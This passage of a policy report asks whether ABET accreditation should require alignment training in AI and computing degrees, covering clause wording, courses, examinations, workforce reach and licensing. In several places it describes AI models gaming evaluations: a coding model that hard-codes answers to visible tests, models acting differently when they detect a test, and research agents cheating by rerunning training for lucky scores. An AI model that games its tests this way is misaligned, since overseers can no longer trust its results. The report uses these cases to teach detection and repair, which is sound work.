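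The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing researchers in North America, gives newer advice in *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026). The paper grew out of two workshops, in December 2025 and January 2026, with 29 participants from 29 institutions. They used "backwards design", which starts with what students should be able to do by the end and then works out how to teach it. This approach would suit alignment, because a department would have to decide what a graduate should be able to find in a faulty model before choosing lecture topics.

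### An illustrative alignment clause

The hazards clause in chemical engineering added seven words to a subject that departments already taught. A similar addition to the AI criteria could extend the topic on design and implementation. In this invented example, the last seven words are new:

> Design and implementation of AI solutions, including the unintended behavior of these solutions.

This wording avoids the term "alignment", which some lecturers may not know or may define differently. It would be easy to add, but a department could satisfy it by pointing to a lesson on debugging, because unintended behaviour includes ordinary programming errors.

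A narrower clause might refer to "behavior that training rewards but developers do not intend". That would clearly cover the coding model that cheats on its tests. But it might leave out a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, since training may never have rewarded what the model does elsewhere. The broader wording is probably safer if CSAB also gives evaluators guidance. As AIChE did for the hazards clause, CSAB could explain what would not satisfy the clause, such as lectures on privacy or ordinary debugging. It could add that students should examine a trained model for behaviour its developers did not want.

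CSAB could also go further than AIChE was able to, because ABET allows program criteria in computing to add a student outcome. Information technology graduates, for instance, must be able to work with "secure computing technologies". The AI outcome could end with these words:

> and to test those solutions for unintended behavior.

A department would then have to show that its students could carry out such tests. It might give them a model with a known fault and mark their reports on what they found. This requirement would be much stronger than adding a topic to the curriculum, but small departments would find it harder to meet because they would need suitable models, computing power and someone able to judge the reports.

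Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027*, either version of the clause would pass through these bodies:

1. CSAB would draft the clause, explain the reasons for it and consult any other ABET societies with a role in AI degrees. Letters of endorsement from those societies would strengthen the proposal.
2. The criteria committee of the Computing Accreditation Commission could accept the proposal, accept part of it or send it back.
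3. The full commission would normally vote on it. Between meetings, the commission's executive committee could approve it with a two-thirds majority.
4. The Computing Area Delegation would decide whether to release it for public comment.
5. The commission would consider the comments and vote again, and the delegation would make the final decision.

The commission can change the wording in response to comments without starting another comment period. The word "secure" seems to have entered the AI criteria this way. Supporters of an alignment clause could therefore try to add it to a related proposal during the comment period, though a large addition would probably meet more resistance than a single word.

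A clause for all computing degrees would go through a slightly different approval process. The commission's criteria committee would propose it, and the commission and the delegation would then vote on it. ABET's full Board of Delegates would not have to approve it, because the board votes only on the general criteria that all four commissions share, and these do not include student outcomes or curriculum.

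The AI criteria took about a year to go from a published draft to a final vote, with first use planned for the following autumn. On the same timetable, an alignment clause published in draft in October 2027 would reach a final vote in autumn 2028, and ABET would first apply it in its 2029–30 reviews.

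## What alignment training teaches now, and whether it can be examined

ABET's new criteria for AI degrees allow a department to teach alignment but do not require it. Requiring it would take content that most experts accept, people who can teach it, and a way to test whether students have learned it. Existing alignment courses teach fairly similar basics, but teachers are scarce, and examiners can reliably mark only some of the skills needed for alignment work.

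### Courses that people choose to take

University courses in alignment are recent. The teacher of one in early 2024 believed it was only the fifth regular alignment course at a major university (*About This Course*, 2024). The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025, which its head teaching assistant describes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Applicants had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. Admitted students reproduced another safety paper with a small change of their own, then wrote a paper and presented a poster.

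Nobody seems to have counted how many machine learning degrees teach alignment. The closest survey, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, sorted the AI courses in 66 AI majors into 13 types, such as robotics and responsible or ethical AI. It had no type for alignment or safety, so an alignment course could have been counted under ethics or "miscellaneous AI".

Most of the larger programmes are outside universities. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course in which groups of about eight people discuss readings with an expert. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. ARENA, a five-week programme in London, teaches the programming skills needed for safety research. MATS is a fellowship in which about 120 people at a time do research with experienced mentors.

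The programmes differ greatly in how selective they are. The figures below for BlueDot Impact come from its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, and its current courses may admit a different share of applicants.

| Programme | Applied or registered interest | Places or offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| Harvard course, autumn 2025 | 274 | about 69 | 25% |
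| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5% |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 | 5% |

The organisers report good results, but many participants wanted a career in AI safety before they arrived. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. ARENA favours applicants who are likely to go into the field. By the end of its 2026 course, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all offered before the course began.

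ARENA's participants also rated their ability to evaluate language models at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards. Self-ratings are weak evidence, as the studies of engineering ethics showed, but a gain this large after weeks of practical work probably reflects some real learning.

A compulsory course would also have to teach students with no interest in the subject. The Harvard assistant wants more universities to offer similar courses, but doubts this one would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and gave little weight to grades. This is a serious concern for ABET, whose AI criteria cover bachelor's degrees.

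People already at work can buy a credential instead. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* costs $795 and has ten modules, and only one has AI safety in its title, alongside security. The exam has six multiple-choice questions on each module, and candidates need 48 correct answers out of 60 to pass. A candidate could get every question on the safety module wrong and still pass with 54. The Cloud Security Alliance says candidates take the exam online, unsupervised and with their notes open. The certificate does not show that its holder can find a fault in a model, though it may be a useful introduction to AI governance and cloud security.

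### What the syllabuses share

*Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compared a small selection of AI safety courses, including ones at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The university courses all taught how modern models work, introduced safety concepts such as alignment and robustness, and had students evaluate models or plan evaluations. BlueDot and ARENA cover similar material, and both teach how developers train models with rewards, how to test for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability (studying a model's internal calculations to explain what it does).

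The courses differ more on what to add to this core. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student group's syllabus, covers AI policy and forecasts of when AI will match human abilities in general. ARENA's taught weeks are entirely technical. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) lists possible topics for a Harvard course, from attacks on models to surveillance and warfare, though Barak did not expect to reach many of them. An accreditor could leave these subjects to each department, because a student can learn how a reward goes wrong without accepting any particular forecast.

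An accreditor would find it harder to settle whether students need to work with real models. ARENA's participants build and test them. Phan and colleagues teach a seven-week course in Japan with no programming, in which students plan evaluations but do not run them. Attendance counts for 20% of the mark and students need more than 60% to pass, so someone who attends every class can pass with just over half of the remaining marks. Of the 19 students who answered a survey, 16 felt they had at least partly achieved the course's goal for ethics and safety. A course like this is cheap and open to students from many backgrounds. But a student who has never run an evaluation may not notice misleading results, and noticing them is a large part of alignment competence.

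A reasonable core for a bachelor's degree would therefore cover how training shapes a model's behaviour, the common ways it goes wrong, and how to test for these failures, with practice on a real model. Methods for supervising systems much more capable than people could remain optional, since researchers do not yet know which will work.

### Who could teach it

Dewi Erwan, the founder of BlueDot Impact, estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full time on "trying to make AI go well". His estimate probably includes policy staff and organisers as well as technical researchers. If universities hired one of these people for each of the roughly 360 accredited computer science degrees in the United States, they would need about one in seven of them. Hiring one for each of the 73 AI majors that *Mapping AI Programs* found in April 2026 would take only about 3%, which is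 one reason to start with AI degrees.

Even Harvard's course relied heavily on one person. It had four teaching assistants for about 69 students, but most project groups went to the head assistant, who was the most involved in AI safety. Chemical engineering departments had a similar shortage of experienced process safety teachers for decades.

Retraining existing lecturers seems more realistic than hiring specialists. People who teach machine learning already know how to train and test a model, so they would mainly need to learn how a good score can mislead. Participants in ARENA's five-week course estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks, but a lecturer would need only part of it to teach the core. Free materials that would help include Harvard's online syllabus and lectures, and *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook from the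 Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

Many of the available experts work for AI companies. ARENA's guest speakers in 2026 included two from Google DeepMind. One reader of the Harvard assistant's article worried that the course was too close to OpenAI to discuss objections to the company's plans. Company researchers often know the most about current models, but a department that depends on them should make sure its students also hear from critics.

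### Repairs that a computer can mark

Examiners can mark a repair to a model fairly reliably when there is an accepted way to measure the fault. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studies ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the user wants).

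The researchers gave the repair work to AI agents. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to apply it to a small model. A separate program then measured the fault with three to five tests and checked that the model had not lost too much general ability. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also held back a test that the agents did not know about, and for all ten faults, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better on it than the original model.

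An examiner could use the same scoring rule for students. For each test, it gives the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieves:

> (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model scores 40% before the repair and 70% afterwards, the student has closed half of the 60-point gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven repairs. A student who closes 50% of the gap on each of two tests scores 50%. Another who closes 90% on one and 10% on the other scores only 30% (√(0.9 × 0.1)), although the ordinary average would also be 50%.

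The hidden test matters because, in a separate experiment, agents that worked on only one test did not find repairs that carried over to other tests. Students should also have to report side effects. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed the check on general ability because it could detect only large losses.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also shows why a take-home version of this examination would fail. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop ideas but could not revise them after seeing results. Even so, an agent costs about $4 an hour, so a student could hand in an excellent repair without understanding it. The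 Harvard assistant similarly worried that AI tools might soon make it too easy to reproduce a paper.

A department could deal with this by supervising the examination or questioning students about their work afterwards. It should also limit the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same training to try to get a higher score by chance.

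### A worked examination task

The following task and its results are invented. Students have four hours in a supervised room. They receive a small coding model, a copy saved before its final training, and the program that calculated its reward during that training. They also get 200 programming problems, each with five tests that the model can read. The reward was the share of these tests that the model's code passed. Its code now passes 96% of them, and students must advise a company on whether to release the model.

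A competent student would go through these steps:

1. **Try new tests.** The student writes tests with different inputs for the same problems and hides them from the model. Its pass rate falls from 96% to 61%.
2. **Compare it with the earlier model.** New tests might simply be harder, but the earlier model passes 58% of the original tests and 57% of the new ones. Training has therefore added 38 points on the tests the model could see and only 4 on the others.
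3. **Read the code.** The student randomly picks 40 programs that pass the original tests but fail the new ones. In 30 of them, the code recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. For example, a program that should find the largest number in a list returns 9 if the list is 3, 9, 2, and otherwise returns the first number. The other ten contain ordinary mistakes. From a sample of 40, the true share of cheating programs is probably between about 60% and 90%.
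4. **Check the explanation.** The student changes the inputs in the visible tests and asks the model for new programs. The stored answers change to match, so the model is copying from the tests in front of it and not just repeating answers it memorised during training.
5. **Repair the reward.** The student changes the reward so that it uses only hidden tests, with new inputs each time. Training then restarts from the earlier model, because the current one has already learned to cheat. A penalty for code that contains test answers would be a weaker repair, since the model might learn to disguise them.
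6. **Test the repair.** The student uses another set of tests that played no part in the training or diagnosis. The student also checks that the model's other abilities have not declined, and looks for new shortcuts, such as interfering with the program that runs the tests.

| Model | Tests used for the reward | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before final training | 58% | 57% |
| After final training | 96% | 61% |
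| Retrained with the repaired reward | 84% | 82% |

The student should advise the company not to release the current model, because the retrained one writes much better software despite scoring lower on the rewarded tests. In a good report, the student would also acknowledge that the retrained model might cheat on other kinds of work, or behave differently when it detects a test. A student who declares the retrained model aligned without these caveats should lose marks.

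The company's problem is realistic. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three experiments with AI agents, found that models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that researchers who read the agents' long records often formed a false impression. A student who picks programs at random and counts the results is less likely to be misled by one striking example.

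This task is fairly easy to mark because the examiner knows what is wrong with the model. Some students should receive a model that makes only ordinary mistakes, because otherwise students could learn to report cheating no matter what they found. The examiner should also change the fault each year and give most of the marks for evidence, so that a lucky guess earns little.

### Judgements that experts dispute

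Alignment researchers also have to judge which problems and methods are worth their time, and this judgement is much harder to mark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5.

Baig and colleagues found that, before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and only judgements made with strong confidence were counted. For the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. They estimated that experienced researchers would match the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time.

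A university could not count on 77% agreement between its examiners, because it cannot discard the students whose work divides opinion. If one examiner graded every student's research proposal, the results might depend heavily on who that examiner was. But agreement in a real class could be well above 53%, because students' proposals would probably vary more in quality than those in the study, which were all written by an AI system and had gone through several rounds of selection. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

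When Baig and colleagues examined why researchers disagreed, they found that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases. A second examiner and a short discussion could often correct such mistakes. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. An examiner cannot fairly mark a student wrong for an expectation that many experts share, but can ask which assumption the proposal depends on and what result would show that it was false, then mark how clearly the student answers.

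MATS already tries to test this kind of judgement. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants in 2026 evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and MATS had a separate label for those who misused AI tools. A fellowship can use a rough test as one of several ways to choose among applicants, but a university needs a more reliable one if a student's degree depends on the result.

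Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that an advanced model is safe may be the hardest judgement to examine. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do it. The paper also points out that human researchers share biases. An examiner with the same bias as a student could give full marks to a wrong answer. Departments can still have students practise these judgements, but high marks would be weak evidence that the students' conclusions were sound.

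### How quickly the content dates

A common objection to a standard curriculum is that alignment research changes too quickly. ARENA's latest course added a chapter on alignment science and several new interpretability techniques. Chen and colleagues note that researchers must keep updating their tests as models improve. ABET moves much more slowly. Under a clause drafted in October 2027, some programmes might not have their first full review until 2034–35. By then, a list of techniques from 2027 would be badly out of date.

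Broad topics last longer than techniques. The plan for the 2024 university course included training with human feedback, interpretability and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. All three are still in BlueDot's course. Researchers were using the methods in the examination task (separate test data, comparison with a baseline and random sampling) long before anyone trained a large language model. Students who learn these methods on today's models can use them on later ones.

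Evaluation methods can go out of date too, for example if models get better at recognising tests. When Chen and colleagues had an agent repair an early version of a commercial model, they rejected any repair that made the model more aware of being evaluated. Students will therefore need to learn how to check whether a model has recognised a test, and the best method may change several times before ABET's next round of reviews.

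The objection is a good reason not to name techniques in an accreditation criterion or to use the same examination questions for years. It is a much weaker reason not to require students to test a model and defend their conclusions, because departments could change the models and faults without waiting for ABET. AI agents may also make knowledge of particular repairs less valuable. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests, agents to search for promising repairs, and people to refine what the agents find. A graduate doing this work would need to recognise a misleading score more than remember the training methods of 2026.

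## How many machine learning practitioners accreditation would reach, and how soon

If ABET required every accredited computing degree to cover alignment, perhaps 0.6% of the American computing workforce would gain thorough training each year. The first students to spend all four years under the requirement would graduate in about 2033. Both figures are rough. A requirement limited to AI degrees would reach far fewer people.

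### A quarter of computing graduates

ABET's *Accreditation Statistics* (2025) reports 673 accredited bachelor's programmes in computing as of October 2025, including 438 in computer science. Those totals include programmes abroad.

No official figure seems to exist for the share of computing graduates who come from accredited computer science degrees, but the random sample of American computer science degrees that Schilling used to study security teaching allows an estimate. The 81 programmes in the sample produced 6,012 graduates a year, an average of 74 each. At that rate, all 359 accredited degrees would produce about 26,600 a year. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor's Earners* reports that 112,720 Americans earned computing bachelor's degrees in 2022–23, so accredited computer science degrees account for about 24% of the total.

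The estimate could easily be off by several percentage points. The sampled programmes had between 3 and 582 graduates a year, with a median of 47, so a few very large ones raise the average. The estimate also leaves out accredited degrees in information systems, information technology and cybersecurity. If those were as large as the computer science degrees, and as likely to be in the United States, the share would rise to 36%. They are probably smaller, so the true share is likely to be between the estimate and 36%.

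Coverage is much lower above the bachelor's level. ABET's computing commission can accredit master's degrees but listed none in October 2025, and it does not accredit doctorates. A researcher with a PhD would therefore have encountered an alignment requirement only if it applied to an earlier degree.

### Departments that opt out

Many of the best-known departments don't have accredited degrees. Oudshoorn, Raj and colleagues, in *The Value of ABET Accreditation to Computing Programs*, checked 21 leading American universities in 2018. Twelve of them, including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Harvard, had no accredited computer science degree. The nine that had one included MIT, Berkeley and Michigan.

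Most of the 12 offered accredited engineering degrees, so they knew how the process worked and apparently chose not to use it for computer science. Programmers do not need a licence, so computer science departments lack the main reason that engineering departments seek accreditation. Even in fields linked to licensing, some departments give up accreditation. NSPE's *Concern for Licensure, Other Implications As Two Schools Drop Chemical Accreditation* (2018) reports that Caltech and Stanford decided not to renew it for chemical engineering.

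Stanford's website told prospective students that ABET accreditation had "no practical significance whatsoever in computer science", according to *Rethinking ABET Accreditation of Computer Science Degree Programs* (Fisher, 2017). A senior member of the department told Fisher that employers already knew the department's reputation. Less famous universities cannot rely on their reputation in this way, but many private ones still opt out. In California, about 60% of public universities with a computer science degree had it accredited, compared with 8% of private ones.

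Employers may value accreditation more than teachers do. Fisher surveyed the industrial advisers to an accredited department, and most of the 22 who replied thought it important or essential to hire from accredited programmes. But they disagreed about whether graduates of those programmes were better prepared. People who advise an accredited department may think more highly of accreditation than most employers do.

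Some departments are giving up accreditation. Wichita State will not renew its computer science accreditation in 2027, mainly because ABET's curriculum conflicts with Kansas's rules for transferring between state universities. The Sunflower's *Wichita State computer science program will not renew accreditation next cycle* reports that the director of the university's computing school also complained about the cost and the amount of data to collect. Tufts planned to give up accreditation after spring 2026, and Swan (2022) told students in *Revised BME and CS ABET Sunsetting Timeline and Process* that the faculty wanted more freedom over the curriculum. Other well-known departments have kept their accreditation, and University of Pennsylvania's *Computer and Information Science* still lists an accredited computer science degree.

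Each new requirement gives departments another reason to drop accreditation, and those that stay can object during the comment period. In February 2025, after reviewing public comments, CSAB stopped a proposal that would have required "substantial coverage" of AI in every accredited computer science degree. The proposal would also have added software engineering, graphics, sustainable computing and other subjects, so commenters may have disliked its length more than its AI content. Still, a separate alignment requirement would probably be harder to pass than a general one on AI.

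### Where practitioners studied

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of frontier developers' technical staff by country, degree and field. The best clue about OpenAI is a chart built from online professional profiles. Briefly's *New ranking*, a summary of news coverage of the chart, lists Stanford well ahead of Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon among the universities OpenAI's employees attended. Two of those four had an accredited computer science degree in 2018. But an employee with a Stanford doctorate may have earned a first degree elsewhere, and the chart covers all staff, not only those who train models.

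Many researchers in the United States probably took their first degree abroad. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens made up nearly half of the people earning AI-relevant PhDs there. Students from abroad earned only 14% of computer science bachelor's degrees in the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey. The definitions differ, since some non-citizens are long-term residents, but that can't explain the whole gap. A requirement for American bachelor's degrees in computer science would miss most people who arrived after their first degree, as well as those who studied physics or mathematics before moving into machine learning.

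Accreditation therefore probably reaches a smaller share of frontier researchers than the 24% estimated for computing graduates. It may reach a larger share of the people who build ordinary AI products, who are much more numerous. Sangarde-Brown (2026) reports in *What share of Europe's AI engineers hold an elite-university degree* that only 8% of European AI engineers have a PhD and 25% have a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The source is a commercial blog, and its results depend on who counts as an AI engineer, but they suggest that a doctorate from a famous department is not the usual way into the field.

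Master's degrees are a more serious gap for this group. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the number of American master's graduates in AI software fields rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024. ABET could accredit their degrees, but only if universities requested it.

### Recognition abroad

National accreditors recognise one another's decisions through the Washington Accord for engineering and the Seoul Accord for computing. Oudshoorn and colleagues explain that the Seoul Accord helps graduates of ABET-accredited degrees work in countries that license computing professionals or value a licence. In Britain, for example, a computer science graduate can apply to become a Chartered Engineer.

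If ABET added alignment to its criteria, accreditors in other countries could keep theirs unchanged and ABET could still recognise their degrees, because recognition does not require identical criteria. The requirement would spread through the accords only if members decided that a degree without alignment was no longer equivalent. It would apply directly to the foreign programmes that ABET itself accredits, but these are a small part of the world's computing education.

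Local rules matter much more for a practitioner who trained in China or Britain, and it is unclear whether either country requires AI degrees to cover alignment.

### A rough estimate of yearly reach

Suppose ABET added alignment to its general criteria for computing. The share of the workforce that gained thorough training each year would be roughly:

> share of new practitioners from accredited degrees × share of those degrees that teach alignment in depth × share of the workforce that is new each year

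With the best available figures, this comes to 24% × 43% × 6%, or about 0.6%.

The 24% is the estimate for computing graduates, and using it here assumes that new ML practitioners come from the same mix of degrees. The 43% is the share of accredited computer science degrees that require a security course, and using it assumes that departments would treat alignment the same way. The 6% is the growth in the number of workers with computing degrees, from 2.44 million in 2023 to 2.58 million in 2024, according to the public statistics website Data USA. The true share of newcomers in a normal year is probably higher, because net growth doesn't count those who replace people who retire or change careers.

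After ten years at this rate, about 46% of the workforce would be new (1 − 0.94¹⁰), and about 5% would have thorough training in alignment.

The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the other two at their central values. The low and high values are judgements rather than measurements.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Yearly reach, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New practitioners from accredited degrees | 10% | 24% | 36% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
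| Accredited degrees that teach alignment in depth | 10% | 43% | 90% | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| Workforce that is new each year | 3% | 6% | 10% | 0.3% to 1.0% |

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, but the depth of teaching matters most because it is the least certain. If most departments added a lecture or two, that number could be 10% or lower. It could approach 90% if students had to show they could test a model and ABET enforced this requirement strictly. ABET's record gives little reason to expect strict enforcement. Its 2025 statistics show that its computing commission gave 111 of 129 programmes the longest interval before their next review and denied accreditation to none.

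The first number may matter more for frontier researchers, because better teaching in accredited bachelor's degrees would make little difference at a company whose researchers mostly studied elsewhere.

Accreditation would reach far fewer practitioners if the requirement applied only to degrees in AI and machine learning. Universities have been slow to seek accreditation under some of ABET's newer criteria. By October 2025 ABET had accredited 54 programmes in cybersecurity, six years after it adopted criteria for them, and only 8 in data science. Suppose 50 American AI degrees eventually gained accreditation, about two thirds of the number that existed in April 2026. If each had 47 graduates a year, the median for accredited computer science degrees, they would produce 2,350 graduates, or 2% of the computing total. The yearly reach would fall to about 0.05%. This figure probably understates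 the benefit, because someone with an AI degree is more likely than most computing graduates to work on machine learning.

### A first full class in 2033

Students who start in autumn 2027, when ABET plans to begin using its AI criteria, will graduate around 2031. An alignment clause would take longer to reach a full class. The dates below assume that CSAB drafts the clause soon and nobody delays it.

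| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| ABET publishes a draft clause | October 2027 |
| Final vote | Autumn 2028 |
| First reviews under the clause | 2029–30 |
| Students who entered in autumn 2029 graduate | 2033 |
| Last accredited programmes have their first full review under the clause | 2034–35 |
| Students who entered after those last reviews graduate | 2039 |

Some departments would move faster. Process safety courses were already spreading in chemical engineering before ABET added its hazards clause, and a computing department could add an alignment course to the final year as soon as it saw the draft. The first students to take that course might then graduate in 2030. The slowest departments might wait until their next accreditation review was due.

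New degrees face a further delay because they must have a graduate before ABET first reviews them. The Rochester Institute of Technology started a bachelor's degree in AI in autumn 2026. A student who began then would normally graduate in spring 2030. ABET could visit that autumn and announce its decision in August 2031.

A university without any accredited computing degree must first pass a readiness review, in which ABET checks its documents. If ABET decides the programme is not ready, the university cannot apply in the next cycle. Oudshoorn and colleagues estimate that a university may need one to three years to change a programme's courses and collect evidence before it applies, though it could do much of this for a new degree before the first students graduate.

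### Forecasts of automated research

AI may be doing much of the research before these students graduate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is more than a year before ABET could first review a degree under an alignment clause, and about five years before the first full class would graduate. OpenAI may miss its target, but some outside observers also expect rapid progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

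Other forecasts leave more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If full automation came in 2040, seven full classes would have graduated under the clause, from 2033 to 2039. Under the central assumptions above, about 3.6% of the computing workforce would have thorough training by then. If OpenAI met its target, the figure would be zero. This gives people worried about the next few years a strong reason to train those who already work on AI, whom a five-week course could reach before ABET published a draft.

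A degree requirement is easier to defend as a precaution in case progress is slower. Erdil's median implies an even chance that full automation will come after 2040, and each extra year would add another class of graduates trained under the requirement.

### Fewer students and fewer beginners

The largest computing classes will probably have graduated before any alignment requirement takes effect. In the Computing Research Association's survey, 83 departments awarded a record 32,266 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025, but the number of new majors in those departments fell by 12.9%. Students take about four years to graduate, so the number of graduates should start to fall before the end of the decade.

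Computing enrolment has continued to fall. It was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 10.4% lower at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). If four-year colleges saw the same rate of decline for two more years, computing enrolment there would be about a third below its 2025 level. The fall at graduate level suggests that the earlier growth in AI master's degrees may not last.

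Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* describes another Computing Research Association survey, in which 62% of 130 universities reported lower computer science enrolment in 2025–26, while AI enrolment grew at 56% of institutions. If students keep moving from computer science to AI degrees, the AI criteria would cover a larger share of future machine learning practitioners.

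Graduates also need to find jobs before their training can affect any AI system. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. If the beginners hired each year made up only 3% of the workforce, the estimated reach would fall from 0.6% to 0.3%.

A department that loses tuition income as enrolment falls may drop accreditation, which is voluntary, to save money, or it may stay accredited in the hope of attracting students. Smaller classes could make practical work on alignment easier to mark, provided the department kept its staff.

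### People who check and deploy models

Automation could make some human skills more valuable, such as recognising a misleading score. Someone with that skill can prevent many more mistakes when checking hundreds of experiments run by AI agents than when running one experiment at a time. This argument for training holds only while people are better than AI at some part of the checking, or while companies insist on human approval. If neither remains true, trained graduates will have much less influence over how companies build AI.

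Far more people deploy AI models than train the most advanced ones. Even frontier developers are hiring many technical staff to help customers use their products. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that these roles made up 17% of OpenAI's job openings in March 2026, while research made up 7%. At Anthropic, the shares were 11% and 12%. These figures cover job openings, not current staff. Customers also need their own staff to adapt and test the models.

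Suppose a bank trains a general-purpose model to handle customer complaints and rewards it for each complaint it closes. The model might learn to close complaints without solving them. A graduate with alignment training would read a sample of the closed cases, ask the customers whether the bank had solved their problem, and change the reward. This work does not require a doctorate or a job at a frontier developer, so an accreditation requirement for bachelor's programs could reach many of the people who do it.

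The same graduate could do much less about a fault that the original developer introduced. The bank could test the model, limit what it was allowed to do or choose another supplier, but it usually could not inspect how the model was trained or retrain it from scratch. Accreditation would therefore probably do more to prevent everyday failures in deployed systems than to correct dangerous behaviour in the most capable models.

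## Who could make universities and AI companies comply

Nobody needs an accredited degree to build an AI system, and only about a quarter of American computing graduates have one. Accreditation alone therefore can't ensure that all practitioners learn alignment. A state could also license practitioners, employers or research funders could require training, a law could make companies train their staff, or frontier developers could open their own training to outside inspection.

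### The licence that few software engineers wanted

Accreditation became powerful in medicine because doctors needed a licence, and state boards refused one to graduates of the worst schools. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to NSPE (2018), the American society for licensed engineers. Early applicants needed nine references and 16 years of engineering experience, or 12 years if they had a bachelor's degree from an accredited programme, according to Black Marble's blog post *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*. An accredited degree therefore reduced the experience requirement by four years, which is a much stronger reason to choose one than any that ABET can offer most computing students today.

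Supporters expected other states to follow. Bagert (1999), in *Licensing software engineers*, wrote that licensing seemed inevitable and that computing societies should concentrate on how to introduce it. The ACM disagreed, and in May 1999 its council declared licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later the ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the council thought the committee was becoming too concerned with helping Texas set an examination.

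ACM (2002) explained the decision. By law, software engineers could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, which required answering questions on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Studying these could take time away from more relevant material. The ACM also feared that the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could consistently produce reliable software, when nobody yet knew enough to make that promise.

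That fear applies even more to alignment, since no examiner can promise that a practitioner's models will always behave as intended. But an alignment licence could certify only that someone knows how to run basic tests and when to distrust a good score, just as a driving licence certifies basic competence without guaranteeing that its holder will never crash.

Licensing went ahead without the ACM. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board began promoting a national examination for software engineers in 2007, and candidates could take it from 2013. NCEES, the council that sets American engineering licence examinations, counted only 81 candidates in five sittings and 19 registrations for April 2018. It dropped the examination after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blames the low numbers on the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, for which many competent software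 engineers lacked the background.

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone needed the licence to get a job. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the examination tested the right things, but it is a clear warning that few people may seek an optional credential. Many investment advisers take the Series 66 examination because states require it.

### Licences for people or for companies

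In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, proposes licensing AI developers. He finds it odd that states license many professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to assist or replace those professionals. Licensing such a varied field all at once would be difficult, so he suggests starting with developers of high-risk systems and systems built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police.

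Other proposals would license companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

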